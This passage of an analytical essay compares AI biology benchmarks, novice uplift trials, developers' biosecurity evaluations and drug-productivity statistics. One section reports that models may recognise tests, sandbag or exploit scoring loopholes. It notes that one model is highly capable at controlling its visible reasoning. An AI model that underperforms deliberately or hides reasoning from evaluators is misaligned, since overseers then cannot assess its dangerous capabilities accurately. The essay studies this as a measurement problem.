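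The uncertainty is wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, and the specialists and professional forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it provides little evidence about the ratio between the groups. But it is strong evidence against the forecast for the AI group, because at 27% about 21 people would have finished instead of four.

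Other results favour AI more. In cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance 5.9% of the time, and one in either direction about twice as often. The gap was wider among people who attended at least 35 sessions, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

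Hong and colleagues then split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because a person who reaches a late step must already have passed the earlier ones. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started and get further.

The team also fitted a statistical model that pools the tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. In this analysis, AI makes success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered one, but it is probably the best single estimate available of how much mid-2025 models helped beginners with lab work.

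The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, was one of the trial's two funders. It had a seat on the advisory board and input into the design, but no authority over the design.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems that need only a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, switching between AI and internet-only conditions between tasks so that each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did long coding and planning tasks. Each worked under a single condition and usually did one task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. In the AI condition, they could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from midway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

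The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets.

| Benchmark | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% | Not given |
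| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% | 41% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Not given | 25% | 33% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench | Not given | 42% | Not given | 61% |

Novices with AI outscored experts on two of these tests but scored lower on the molecular biology test. The comparison slightly favors the novices because they had more time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

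The AI models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49% by themselves, while novices using them scored 25%. Although 81% of participants obtained direct answers to key questions from the AI, 83% also tried to check its output, and about half were unsure what to do when different models disagreed. People who deferred to the models more tended to score higher, but deferring is a good strategy only if the model is usually right.

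Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, is one of two exceptions. Novices with AI scored 28% on it, against 21% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues credit the back-and-forth between person and model. But some participants found the exam's questions online, and the team stopped collecting data on it early, so leaked answers may explain part of the gain.

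On the long virology planning task, the group without AI scored slightly higher, 58% against 53%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that task, so much of the searching was already done. The study team also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

The participants necessarily knew whether they had AI, and people who expect help may try harder. Only ten people answered most of the written questions, so the result also depends on who they were.

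### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a much smaller version of the bench trial. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days on a common exercise, getting bacteria to produce the precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

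Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. If AI made no difference, a random split of the ten people would put at least three of the four first-time finishers in the AI group about 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the pilot was too small for a significant result.

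The exercise was also too easy to reveal much, since most of the control group eventually completed it. Experts briefly helped anyone who was stuck, which would tend to narrow the gap between the groups. The observers' notes from the pilot are more useful. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model did not have this problem, but its answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down.

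Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that anyone can run these trials with enough people to reach statistical significance, and instead recommend closely observing how people use the AI. Hong's trial partly answers that doubt because it had 15 times as many people, but its main result was still inconclusive.

### Developers' own trials

AI companies run uplift trials before releasing models, mainly to decide which safeguards to apply. In Anthropic's trials of protocol writing, participants write a laboratory plan, which graders score, but do no laboratory work. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the control group, and those using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high.

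The increase from 1.82 to 1.97 is 8%. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies often had only 8 to 10 participants, and in a group of that size one unusually good or bad plan could move the ratio by more than that. The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. If people without AI score 40%, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, however good the model becomes.

Results like these have affected how companies release models. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. These decisions were precautionary and do not show that anyone measured a dangerous level of help.

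By 2026, Anthropic's published evidence relied more on expert judgement. For Mythos 5.1, the company asked specialists to plan dangerous scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight that only a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. The company decided to treat Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but not as able to replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

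Anthropic also worked with Frontier Design Group on a 16-hour exercise in which five teams tried to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using language models. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

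*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Graders estimated that teams would need 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Participants had only 16 hours, so if the estimate is right, the model made them more than seven times as fast. But no submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans it helped them write faster may not work.

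Neither exercise had a control group. Anthropic instead reports what participants believed. Seven of nine said the crop task would have been impossible without Mythos 5.1, and 27 of 32 said the same of two tasks with Mythos 5.2. Such beliefs can be misleading. Over the weeks of Hong's trial, people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less confident that it had.

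### Why written tests and bench results diverge

Hong's trial found a gain of about 1.4 times and Zhang's about 3.5 times, though both used models of the same generation. Part of this gap comes from different baselines. Novices without AI got about 5% of the written problems right, so their accuracy could rise by at most a factor of 20. In cell culture, 55% succeeded without AI, so the success rate could rise by at most a factor of 1.8. The uncertainty intervals also overlap slightly. Zhang's runs from about 2.4 to 5.3 when converted from odds to accuracy, and the top of Hong's is 2.6. The results differ, but less clearly than the headline figures suggest.

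The usual explanation for the rest is tacit skill, the practical know-how people learn by watching and doing, such as how to keep samples free of contamination or what healthy cells look like. Text conveys it badly. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Benchmarks can't test whether a person has the manual skill to carry out an answer.

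Tacit skill does not explain all of the results, though. Hong's team expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on tacit skill, but it was the core task that most people completed and the one where AI helped most clearly. The AI group did no better than the control group at molecular cloning, the assembly of pieces of DNA, where much of the difficulty is choosing the right pieces and materials. The models often gave people the wrong sequences and reagents, which is a failure of knowledge and reasoning. Hong's team had chosen these models partly for their high scores on benchmarks of cloning and protocols, which evidently overstated how reliable the models would be when novices asked the questions.

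That points to how people use the models, which researchers call elicitation. Specialists write benchmark questions with the right terms and the details that matter. A beginner may not know which details matter and may not notice a wrong answer. Anthropic's testers saw this with Mythos 5.1. It gave optimistic plans and corrected them readily when challenged, so users who knew enough to challenge it caught its mistakes and others carried them forward.

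In Hong's trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment is among the more useful things to show a model. Some participants hardly used the models at all. Those who used them more did not do better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Better prompting might have, but a four-hour course may not be enough to teach it.

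A benchmark question takes minutes and the longest of Zhang's tasks took 13 hours, but Hong's bench trial ran for eight weeks, and a mistake early on could waste days of later work. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found quantities wrong by a factor of ten and yield figures that were guesses, and Anthropic notes that the model misses how errors compound over a programme with many steps. The time limit can also hide a benefit of AI. When Hong's trial stopped, the AI group had got further through most of the tasks, and some of its members might have finished with another month.

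Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model that holds back on a question about dangerous biology will score too low, and one that finds a loophole in the scoring will score too high. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release as a result. Anthropic's monitoring found no case of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming. But the company also rated it among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, one of the main places testers look for such behaviour. Even the version without safeguards refused or underperformed on a small share of sensitive biology tasks.

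Deliberate underperformance on written tests cannot explain why models do better on those tests than in laboratory work, because their true ability would then be higher than their scores and the gap would be wider. It could, however, make a saturated benchmark harder to interpret, since a plateau in scores might reflect deliberate underperformance as well as a shortage of questions that the model can still learn to answer.

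### How old the tested models are

| Evidence | Models | Released | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos pilot | o1 | Late 2024 | About 2 years |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | Mainly o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others of that generation | Early to mid-2025 | 18 to 22 months |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory trial | Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 added partway through | Spring to August 2025 | 16 to 21 months |
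| Anthropic's protocol-writing trials | Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 | May and November 2025 | 18 and 12 months |
| Crop-disease exercise, expert ratings | Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 3 months |
| Latest 16-hour exercises | Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Under 1 month |

The controlled trials are the oldest evidence in the table because a trial takes months to plan, run and analyse. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before Hong's trial ended, so participants had little time to learn to use it.

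Some of the failures that held people back in 2025 may have eased. Wrong DNA sequences were a main obstacle in cloning, and Hong and colleagues note that Biomni Lab, a newer system built for biology, makes far fewer errors in sequence analysis. Mythos 5.1 can match top specialists at predicting and designing RNA sequences in a two-hour test. Beginners also have more practice with AI now. These changes suggest that a bench trial today would show a larger gain than 1.4 times. However, reviewers complained that Mythos 5.1 glosses over practical obstacles and presents guesses as if they were figures, and mistakes of this kind harm beginners most in a laboratory.

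## How the two kinds of measure compare

The leading models of late 2026 outscore human experts on several biology tests, yet the number of drugs approved per dollar has hardly changed since 2010. Both can be true because benchmarks measure the model itself, while drug statistics measure the output of an industry in which some people use AI. Uplift trials fall between the two, since they measure how well a person performs with the model.

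| | Drug productivity figures | Benchmarks | Uplift trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Medicines, success rates and development times | Right answers or good designs on set tasks | How much better people do with AI than without it |
| Whose ability | Companies, hospitals, regulators and AI together | The model and the software that runs it | A person and a model together |
| Delay | One to four years for time to candidate, over ten for approvals | Days or weeks, often before release | Several months to more than a year |
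| Smallest gain they can show | About 18% between two five-year approval counts | A few points, until scores saturate | Roughly a doubling, with 150 people |
| Control group | None in the totals, a matched group in a few studies | Expert scores, for comparison only | Yes, usually assigned at random |
| Ways to game them | Generous "AI" labels, easy targets, unreported failures | Training on the questions, tuning to the test | An easy task or a weak control group |
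| Cost | Low, because companies have already paid for the trials | Moderate, mostly experts' time to write questions | High: Hong's bench trial scheduled about 24,000 hours of laboratory sessions |

Drug discovery figures tend to understate AI's usefulness in biology because they miss gains at steps that do not limit overall productivity, while benchmarks tend to overstate it because the abilities they measure may not carry over to real work. The two therefore serve as loose lower and upper bounds. Uplift trials could narrow the range between them, but the largest ones tested models from 2025.

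### Solow's remark about computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Bender's group asks whether the same is true of AI in drug research. Shaywitz, a member of the group, quotes its conclusion that evidence of clinical impact is "disappointingly limited". In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) contrast this conclusion with the more than $40 billion that venture investors have put into AI drug companies this decade.

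Solow's puzzle went away for a while when American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and stayed higher for about ten years. Economists' explanations for the delay were that computers were still a small part of companies' equipment, official statistics missed improvements in quality, and companies took years to reorganise their work around the machines. Similar explanations could apply to drug research, where AI-enabled drugs are a small share of the total and an approval count gives a cure the same weight as a slight improvement.

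Scannell, in his interview with Lubroth, borrows an analogy from Shaywitz to explain why drug companies are slow to reorganise around AI. When American factories first adopted electricity, they replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. Output barely improved. The big gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt their factories around small motors at each workstation. Scannell suspects that many self-described AI-native companies are still at the single-motor stage, and that nobody yet knows what the rebuilt drug company will look like.

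The parallel with computers and electricity is encouraging partly because people chose technologies that eventually paid off. Cheaper sequencing and other earlier advances in drug research did not visibly raise its productivity. National productivity figures can also rise within about a year of factories speeding up, whereas drug approvals would take a decade to rise even if AI had already transformed discovery.

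### Too little time has passed

Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) offered the simplest explanation for the delay, that drug development takes ten years and is deliberately slow to protect patients. This is hard to dispute for approvals, since the drugs approved in 2026 mostly began as molecules chosen around 2016. Santoro (2026), in the University of Chicago's ProMarket, expected Phase III trials to provide the first real evidence by the end of 2026. That now looks too early, because rentosertib's Phase III results should come around 2029, and zasocitinib, which has already done well in late trials, is only loosely connected to AI.

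The delay explains less about the stages that finish sooner. According to Primack and Rychlewski, Bender's group also notes that many of AI's supporters had promised shorter timelines, so they can't use long timelines as an excuse.

Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a news report, quotes top scientists at some of the largest drug companies as saying that AI has cut the time to produce new molecules and move them into the clinic by up to half this year. The companies are describing their own work, "up to half" is a best case, and nobody has compared the projects with similar ones run without AI. Even if every company halved that time, the cost per approval would fall by only about 5% in the worked example, so a real gain could easily go unnoticed in industry totals.

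### Trials and regulation as the limit

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in an interview that clinical trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he confuses a drug's chance of passing a trial with the time the trial takes. She argues that even if a drug is certain to work, doctors still have to give it to people and wait to see what happens.

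Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones after the menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal test for it, in rats without ovaries, and 83.7% of its Phase III trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Only two drugs are in late-stage development, though Scannell's theory of predictive validity would suggest a thriving field. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

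Trial costs may not be the only reason. A new osteoporosis drug would also have to beat the cheap off-patent ones doctors can already prescribe, which is the "better than the Beatles" problem again. Still, the case shows that a good early test is not enough by itself to produce more medicines.

Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research. The FDA accepted a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that stands in for longer survival, in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research money. The study's economists estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by between 7% and 23%. If that is right, shorter trials would bring more drugs to market, as well as bringing them sooner.

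Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to an essay by Daphne Koller, estimates that AI could cut 12 to 19 months, or 11–17%, from the 108 months between choosing a drug candidate and launching it. Of the 108 months, it assigns 54 to treating and observing patients, 26 to running the trials, 16 to the regulator's review and 12 to safety work before human trials. It assumes that AI could remove 40–60% of the time spent running trials and 10–25% of the time spent on early safety work, but none of the rest.

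The percentages are assumptions, and Koller's company stands to benefit from the view that biology is the hard part. But in the calculation, observing patients takes 54 months by itself, so the one-year programme Amodei forecasts would have to cut that time by more than three-quarters. Only better surrogate endpoints or drugs with much larger effects could do that.

A later essay, Teslo's *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026), describes a baby whom doctors saved with a gene-editing treatment made only for him. The scientists know how to do it again, but high manufacturing costs, due partly to regulation, make it hard to repeat for the next child. Some AI researchers also accept that progress depends on more than intelligence. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, that legal limits and the ways AI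 can act on the physical world will matter greatly, though they leave both outside their forecasts.

Regulation cannot be the whole explanation, because about nine in ten drugs that enter trials never win approval, and changing the rules cannot make an ineffective drug work. Teslo argues that faster early trials would also reduce these failures, by producing the human data that AI needs to predict which drugs will work. In Australia, she writes, an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator only has to be notified. Industry leaders told her that sites there can start treating patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

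### Missing data on human disease

Koller and Scannell think the main problem comes earlier, in the biology. Shaywitz explains that AI does best when it has plenty of relevant data, a precise goal, and quick, cheap, reliable feedback. Koller's example is computer code, which a compiler can check at once. A drug's real test is whether patients get better, which can take years and cost millions to find out.

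Koller divides drug discovery into finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to the right patients. AI's most visible progress has been in making the drug. *Introducing Deep Phenotype*, from her company insitro, describes the danger of making better drugs for the wrong mechanisms as building "better keys" for the "wrong locks".

The history of drug chemistry supports her. Around 1991, poor absorption and similar problems caused about 40% of drug failures. Companies then introduced cheap laboratory tests for these properties, and by 2000 the share was about 10%. Failures from lack of benefit did not improve, according to Deep Phenotype, and approvals per dollar kept falling. AI may now be repeating this success with a wider range of chemical problems. (A share of failures can also fall because other failures become more common, so the 40%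 and 10% overstate what is known about the chemistry.)

Another study covered 640 new drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008. Of the drugs that failed, 57% failed for lack of benefit and 17% because of safety problems. Some of those that failed for lack of benefit probably had the right target but a poor molecule or a badly designed trial.

AstraZeneca's record suggests that better decisions can raise drug success rates substantially without modern AI. The company set strict rules for checking targets, confirming that enough of the drug reached them, and choosing patients. Its success rate from candidate drug to the end of Phase III rose from 4% for 2005–2010 to 19% for 2012–2016. The company reported that the main remaining cause of failure was then a wrong idea about the disease. Other things may have changed at AstraZeneca between those periods, so the rules may not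 account for the whole increase.

Deep Phenotype estimates how much biology remains unmeasured. Humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes and several hundred types of cell. Switching off each gene in each cell type would take roughly ten million experiments, without accounting for dose, time, disease or combinations of genes. Researchers have tested about 10,000 such changes, or about a thousandth of the total, in fewer than a hundred cellular settings and mostly in laboratory cell lines.

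What AI can learn depends on more than the size of a dataset. AlphaFold's database of predicted structures takes up only one or two terabytes, while the main collections of single-cell data take up 10 to 50. Protein folding follows the same physics in every species, so researchers could pool data from all of them. Data on brain diseases transfers much less well between species. For example, the two mouse models researchers use most for Alzheimer's disease reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes found in human patients.

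Koller agrees that making a good drug doesn't require all ten million experiments. Genetic evidence already raises the odds of success without a complete map. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, also regards predicting how cells respond to disease-causing changes as the central problem, but she is optimistic that AI can help solve it by finding mechanisms that several diseases share. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much new measurement AI will need before it can choose targets well.

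### Tests that overstate useful ability

The gap could also come from how AI is tested. Drug Target Review (2026) observes that the field spent years measuring AI on computer benchmarks, which did not guarantee that its designs would work in a laboratory. It reports that published laboratory tests of AI designs became more common in early 2026.

Bender's group distinguishes validating a model from validating the process that uses it. Two models can have the same overall score even if one is better at finding the few molecules worth pursuing and the other is better at rejecting bad ones. Which model is more useful depends on the project. The important test is whether the model improves decisions, such as which experiment to run or which programme to stop.

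A high score can also rest on a pattern that has little to do with the chemistry. The supplement to the group's *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes a study that compared bitter and non-bitter compounds and found that parts of sugar rings were typical of the bitter ones. Many natural products are bitter and happen to carry sugars, but sugar rings do not generally explain bitterness. A model that learned this association could do well on similar compounds and fail on new ones.

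Benchmark scores also depend on things other than the model. Scale AI, which tests AI agents on drug discovery tasks, found that some agents' scores rose by as much as 17 points when testers changed the harness, the software that manages an agent's tools and decides how long it keeps working. Telling an agent which steps to take, without revealing the answer, also affected scores. A company may therefore get far more or far less from a model than the benchmark score suggests, depending on whether it has experienced drug hunters.

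This explanation fits Hong's laboratory trial, in which models with high scores helped beginners only modestly. It fits tests on unpublished data less well. In Dyno's RNA task, for example, the leading models match top specialists at work that companies pay people to do. Overstated scores probably explain part of the gap, but less of it than when most benchmarks were multiple-choice quizzes.

### Gains too diluted to see

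AI may already be helping drug discovery, and the systems and tests may both be sound, but the gains may be too diluted to change the industry average. The Century of Biology predicts that these gains will appear first in the returns of small discovery companies.

IQVIA's comparison of small companies offers some evidence of dilution in Phase I, but dilution cannot explain why the AI-enabled group itself shows no clear gain in Phase II.

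AstraZeneca's Sharon Barr told reporters that the company uses AI in every part of discovery and development. If other large companies do the same, most new projects will soon involve AI, and by the end of the decade dilution by projects without it will no longer explain flat early-stage figures.

### The optimists' case

OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) argues for optimism from the same facts that sceptics use. Since 1992, the FDA's average review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9, while trials have become longer. OpenAI calls clinical trials the real bottleneck and says AI's gains will stall unless the United States builds more capacity to test and manufacture drugs.

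OpenAI expects AI to have its deepest effect by connecting fields. Biomedicine now has more than 20 specialities, and experts in one often struggle to judge work in another. A model trained on all of them can help experts in one understand another. For example, a geneticist can predict the effects of a mutation without becoming a biophysicist, and a drug team no longer waits months for a protein structure.

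If that is right, general models should eventually help with choosing targets, the step that Koller thinks AI has barely improved. The disagreement is about whether the missing knowledge is already in the literature, scattered across specialities, where models can find it, or still has to be measured in experiments.

OpenAI's evidence is suggestive but limited. About 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced life-science work, three-quarters of them to find and compare papers, but this measures adoption more than results. In one case, doctors noticed that a patient with a rare food allergy could eat wheat while taking dupilumab, an eczema drug. Before anyone had published this, a colleague gave GPT-5 Pro an anonymised version of the case, and the model ranked dupilumab first among possible treatments. This is impressive, but it is a single case that OpenAI chose to describe.

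A more solid result came from Ginkgo Bioworks, which connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds covering more than 36,000 sets of conditions, the model proposed experiments and used the results to plan the next round. It cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The task had the quick, cheap feedback that Koller says AI needs, so the result supports both her account and OpenAI's. It also suggests that AI could help collect some of the missing data.

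Optimists and sceptics disagree less about trials than their tone suggests. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI could shorten the clinical phases by more than 20%. On Paul's figures, a 20% cut is about 16 months, which is within Deep Phenotype's range of 12 to 19 months.

The Century of Biology describes larger gains that depend on changes outside AI. Its author asks whether approvals could rise from about 50 a year to 500 if trials cost a tenth as much and there were hundreds of new surrogate endpoints. He also thinks some of AI's benefits will not show up as efficiency. Moderna and Merck are testing a cancer vaccine that uses an algorithm to choose targets from each patient's own tumour. In an earlier trial, patients with melanoma who received it with an existing drug had a 49% lower risk of recurrence or death after five years. If regulators approve the vaccine, it will add one to the yearly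 count of approvals, although the companies will design a new product for every patient.

### What to expect in the next few years

Several of these explanations are probably true at once. But they imply different outcomes, so results due before about 2030 should help to distinguish them. By Paul's timings, a molecule finishes Phase II about five years after the company chooses it, so Phase II results from 2027 to 2029 will mostly involve molecules chosen between 2022 and 2024.

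| If this is the main explanation | Expect by about 2030 | This would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time has passed | Approvals change little, but AI-enabled drugs pull ahead in Phase II | Average Phase II results after 100 or more AI-enabled drugs |
| Trials and regulation are the limit | Output rises where rules change, with or without AI | Much shorter trials without new rules or endpoints |
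| Data on human disease are missing | Faster discovery and good Phase I results, but average Phase II results on new targets | New targets chosen by AI succeed far more often than others |
| Tests overstate ability | Scores rise, but people gain little more from AI than in 2025 | A large gain in a repeat of Hong's trial with 2026 models |
| Gains are diluted | Small AI-focused companies earn better returns first, then the industry average improves | AI-focused companies do no better than similar ones |

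A rise in total approvals would be weak evidence of AI's biological capability, because the FDA's recent reforms could cause one as easily as AI could. The Phase II success rate for drugs with new targets would be more informative. Koller and Scannell would expect little change in that rate without better data, whereas someone who blames only the delay would expect a clear gain. The bench trial would be the quickest to repeat, since it takes months instead of years.

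### Drug output and misuse

Flat drug output is weak reassurance that AI cannot help someone cause harm with biology, because most of the things that hold back medicines would not hold back an attacker.

A new medicine has to help people with a disease that researchers often only partly understand, without harming them, and usually has to work better than older drugs. The company then has to convince a regulator and find buyers. Someone who wants to do harm doesn't need proof of benefit, approval or a market, and may only want to copy something that already exists, so AI could be dangerous even if it made no progress in treating Alzheimer's disease.

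Practical skill, equipment and materials limit work in any laboratory, so Teslo's argument that intelligence is often not the main bottleneck partly applies outside drug discovery too. But drug approvals do not measure how much AI helps people overcome those limits. Uplift trials measure that directly, and Hong's trial found only modest help for beginners in 2025. Approvals would also give a very late warning, because they reflect tools from about ten years earlier.

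Rising drug output would also be poor evidence of danger. Output could go up because AI found trial patients faster or because the FDA asked for one large trial instead of two. Even if AI was designing better molecules, its users would be trained specialists with well-equipped laboratories, and their success would not show what a novice could do. Faster discovery of drugs for unfamiliar targets might be some evidence that AI helps experts make new things, which bears on the rarer risk of an expert attacker. Benchmarks and exercises with experts can test whether AI gives that help years sooner than drug output can.

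The same figures come up on the other side of the safety debate. Primack and Rychlewski report that AI's advocates argued in September 2026 that slowing frontier development would delay life-saving medicines. Flat output does not refute this, because the medicines might still come later. How much a slowdown would harm patients depends on what limits drug research. If the limit is trials or missing data, pausing work on new models would harm them less than pausing trial reform or data collection. If OpenAI is right that models can find targets in the existing literature, pausing work on new models would harm them more.

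### Better measures and the data they need

Measures of single stages would track AI's ability much better than approvals per dollar would. The table gives rough delays, counted from the start of a project except where noted.

| Measure | What it would track | Delay | Data that analysts lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and number of molecules made per candidate | Design of molecules | 1–4 years | Start dates for every project, including abandoned ones, and how familiar each target was |
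| Phase I failures by cause | Prediction of safety and absorption | 4–7 years | The reason for each failure |
| Phase II success on new targets | Choice of targets | 6–10 years | AI's role, recorded before the trial, along with the genetic evidence and the method of choosing patients |
| Forecasts of Phase II results, registered in advance | Prediction of effects in patients | 2–3 years from the forecast | Dated forecasts and full results, including failures |

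Time to candidate is the quickest measure to respond. A company could test AI's effect on it by randomly assigning approved projects to teams with and without its AI tools, then comparing how long they take. Suppose ordinary projects take three years on average, with a standard deviation of one year. If AI halved the time, as some large companies suggest, about eight projects in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a 20% saving would take about 45 in each group. Large companies run enough projects for the smaller test, though few managers would want to withhold tools they believe in.

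Phase II success on new targets would be the best measure of whether AI understands disease, but there are few such targets. Deep Phenotype cites a consultancy's count of about 350 new targets that entered the industry's pipeline from 2020 to 2024, with 70% still in preclinical work, which leaves about 105 in trials. At Chancellor's Phase I rate, around 49 of those would reach Phase II. If new targets succeeded at the industry's usual 28%, about 14 would pass, and about 20 would have to pass to show a clear improvement. Even if AI had chosen all the targets, analysts could detect only a large gain. The number of new targets is also falling, from around 100 a year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024.

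Registered forecasts would avoid most of the delay. A 2026 model could predict the trial results of drugs now entering Phase II, and analysts could score its predictions by 2029 instead of waiting until 2036 for results from drugs it had helped to design. The results could not be in the model's training data. The forecasts would need a baseline, such as predictions by experienced drug developers or the average success rate for each disease. They would still test only how well the model judges other people's drugs, which is easier than inventing a good drug.

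Early signs from patients, such as a protein in the blood that falls when a drug is working, could speed this up. Shaywitz, who worked on such markers at Merck, warns that coming sooner does not by itself make a measure useful. Researchers have to show that it predicts the later outcome, which means collecting both for many patients. Regulators are even harder to convince. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have them accept bone density as a substitute for fractures in osteoporosis trials. She attributes the difficulty to problems outside the science: companies held the trial data separately, few people would pay for work that would benefit everyone, and the approval process was long and unclear.

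Scannell told Lubroth that companies have little reason to fix this alone. Once early trial results reveal a target, a competitor can copy it without paying for the laboratory model used to find it. Scientists who admit that their models are poor may also see their programmes cut. Shaywitz suggests that disease foundations, public funders and groups of companies could pay for the shared data instead.
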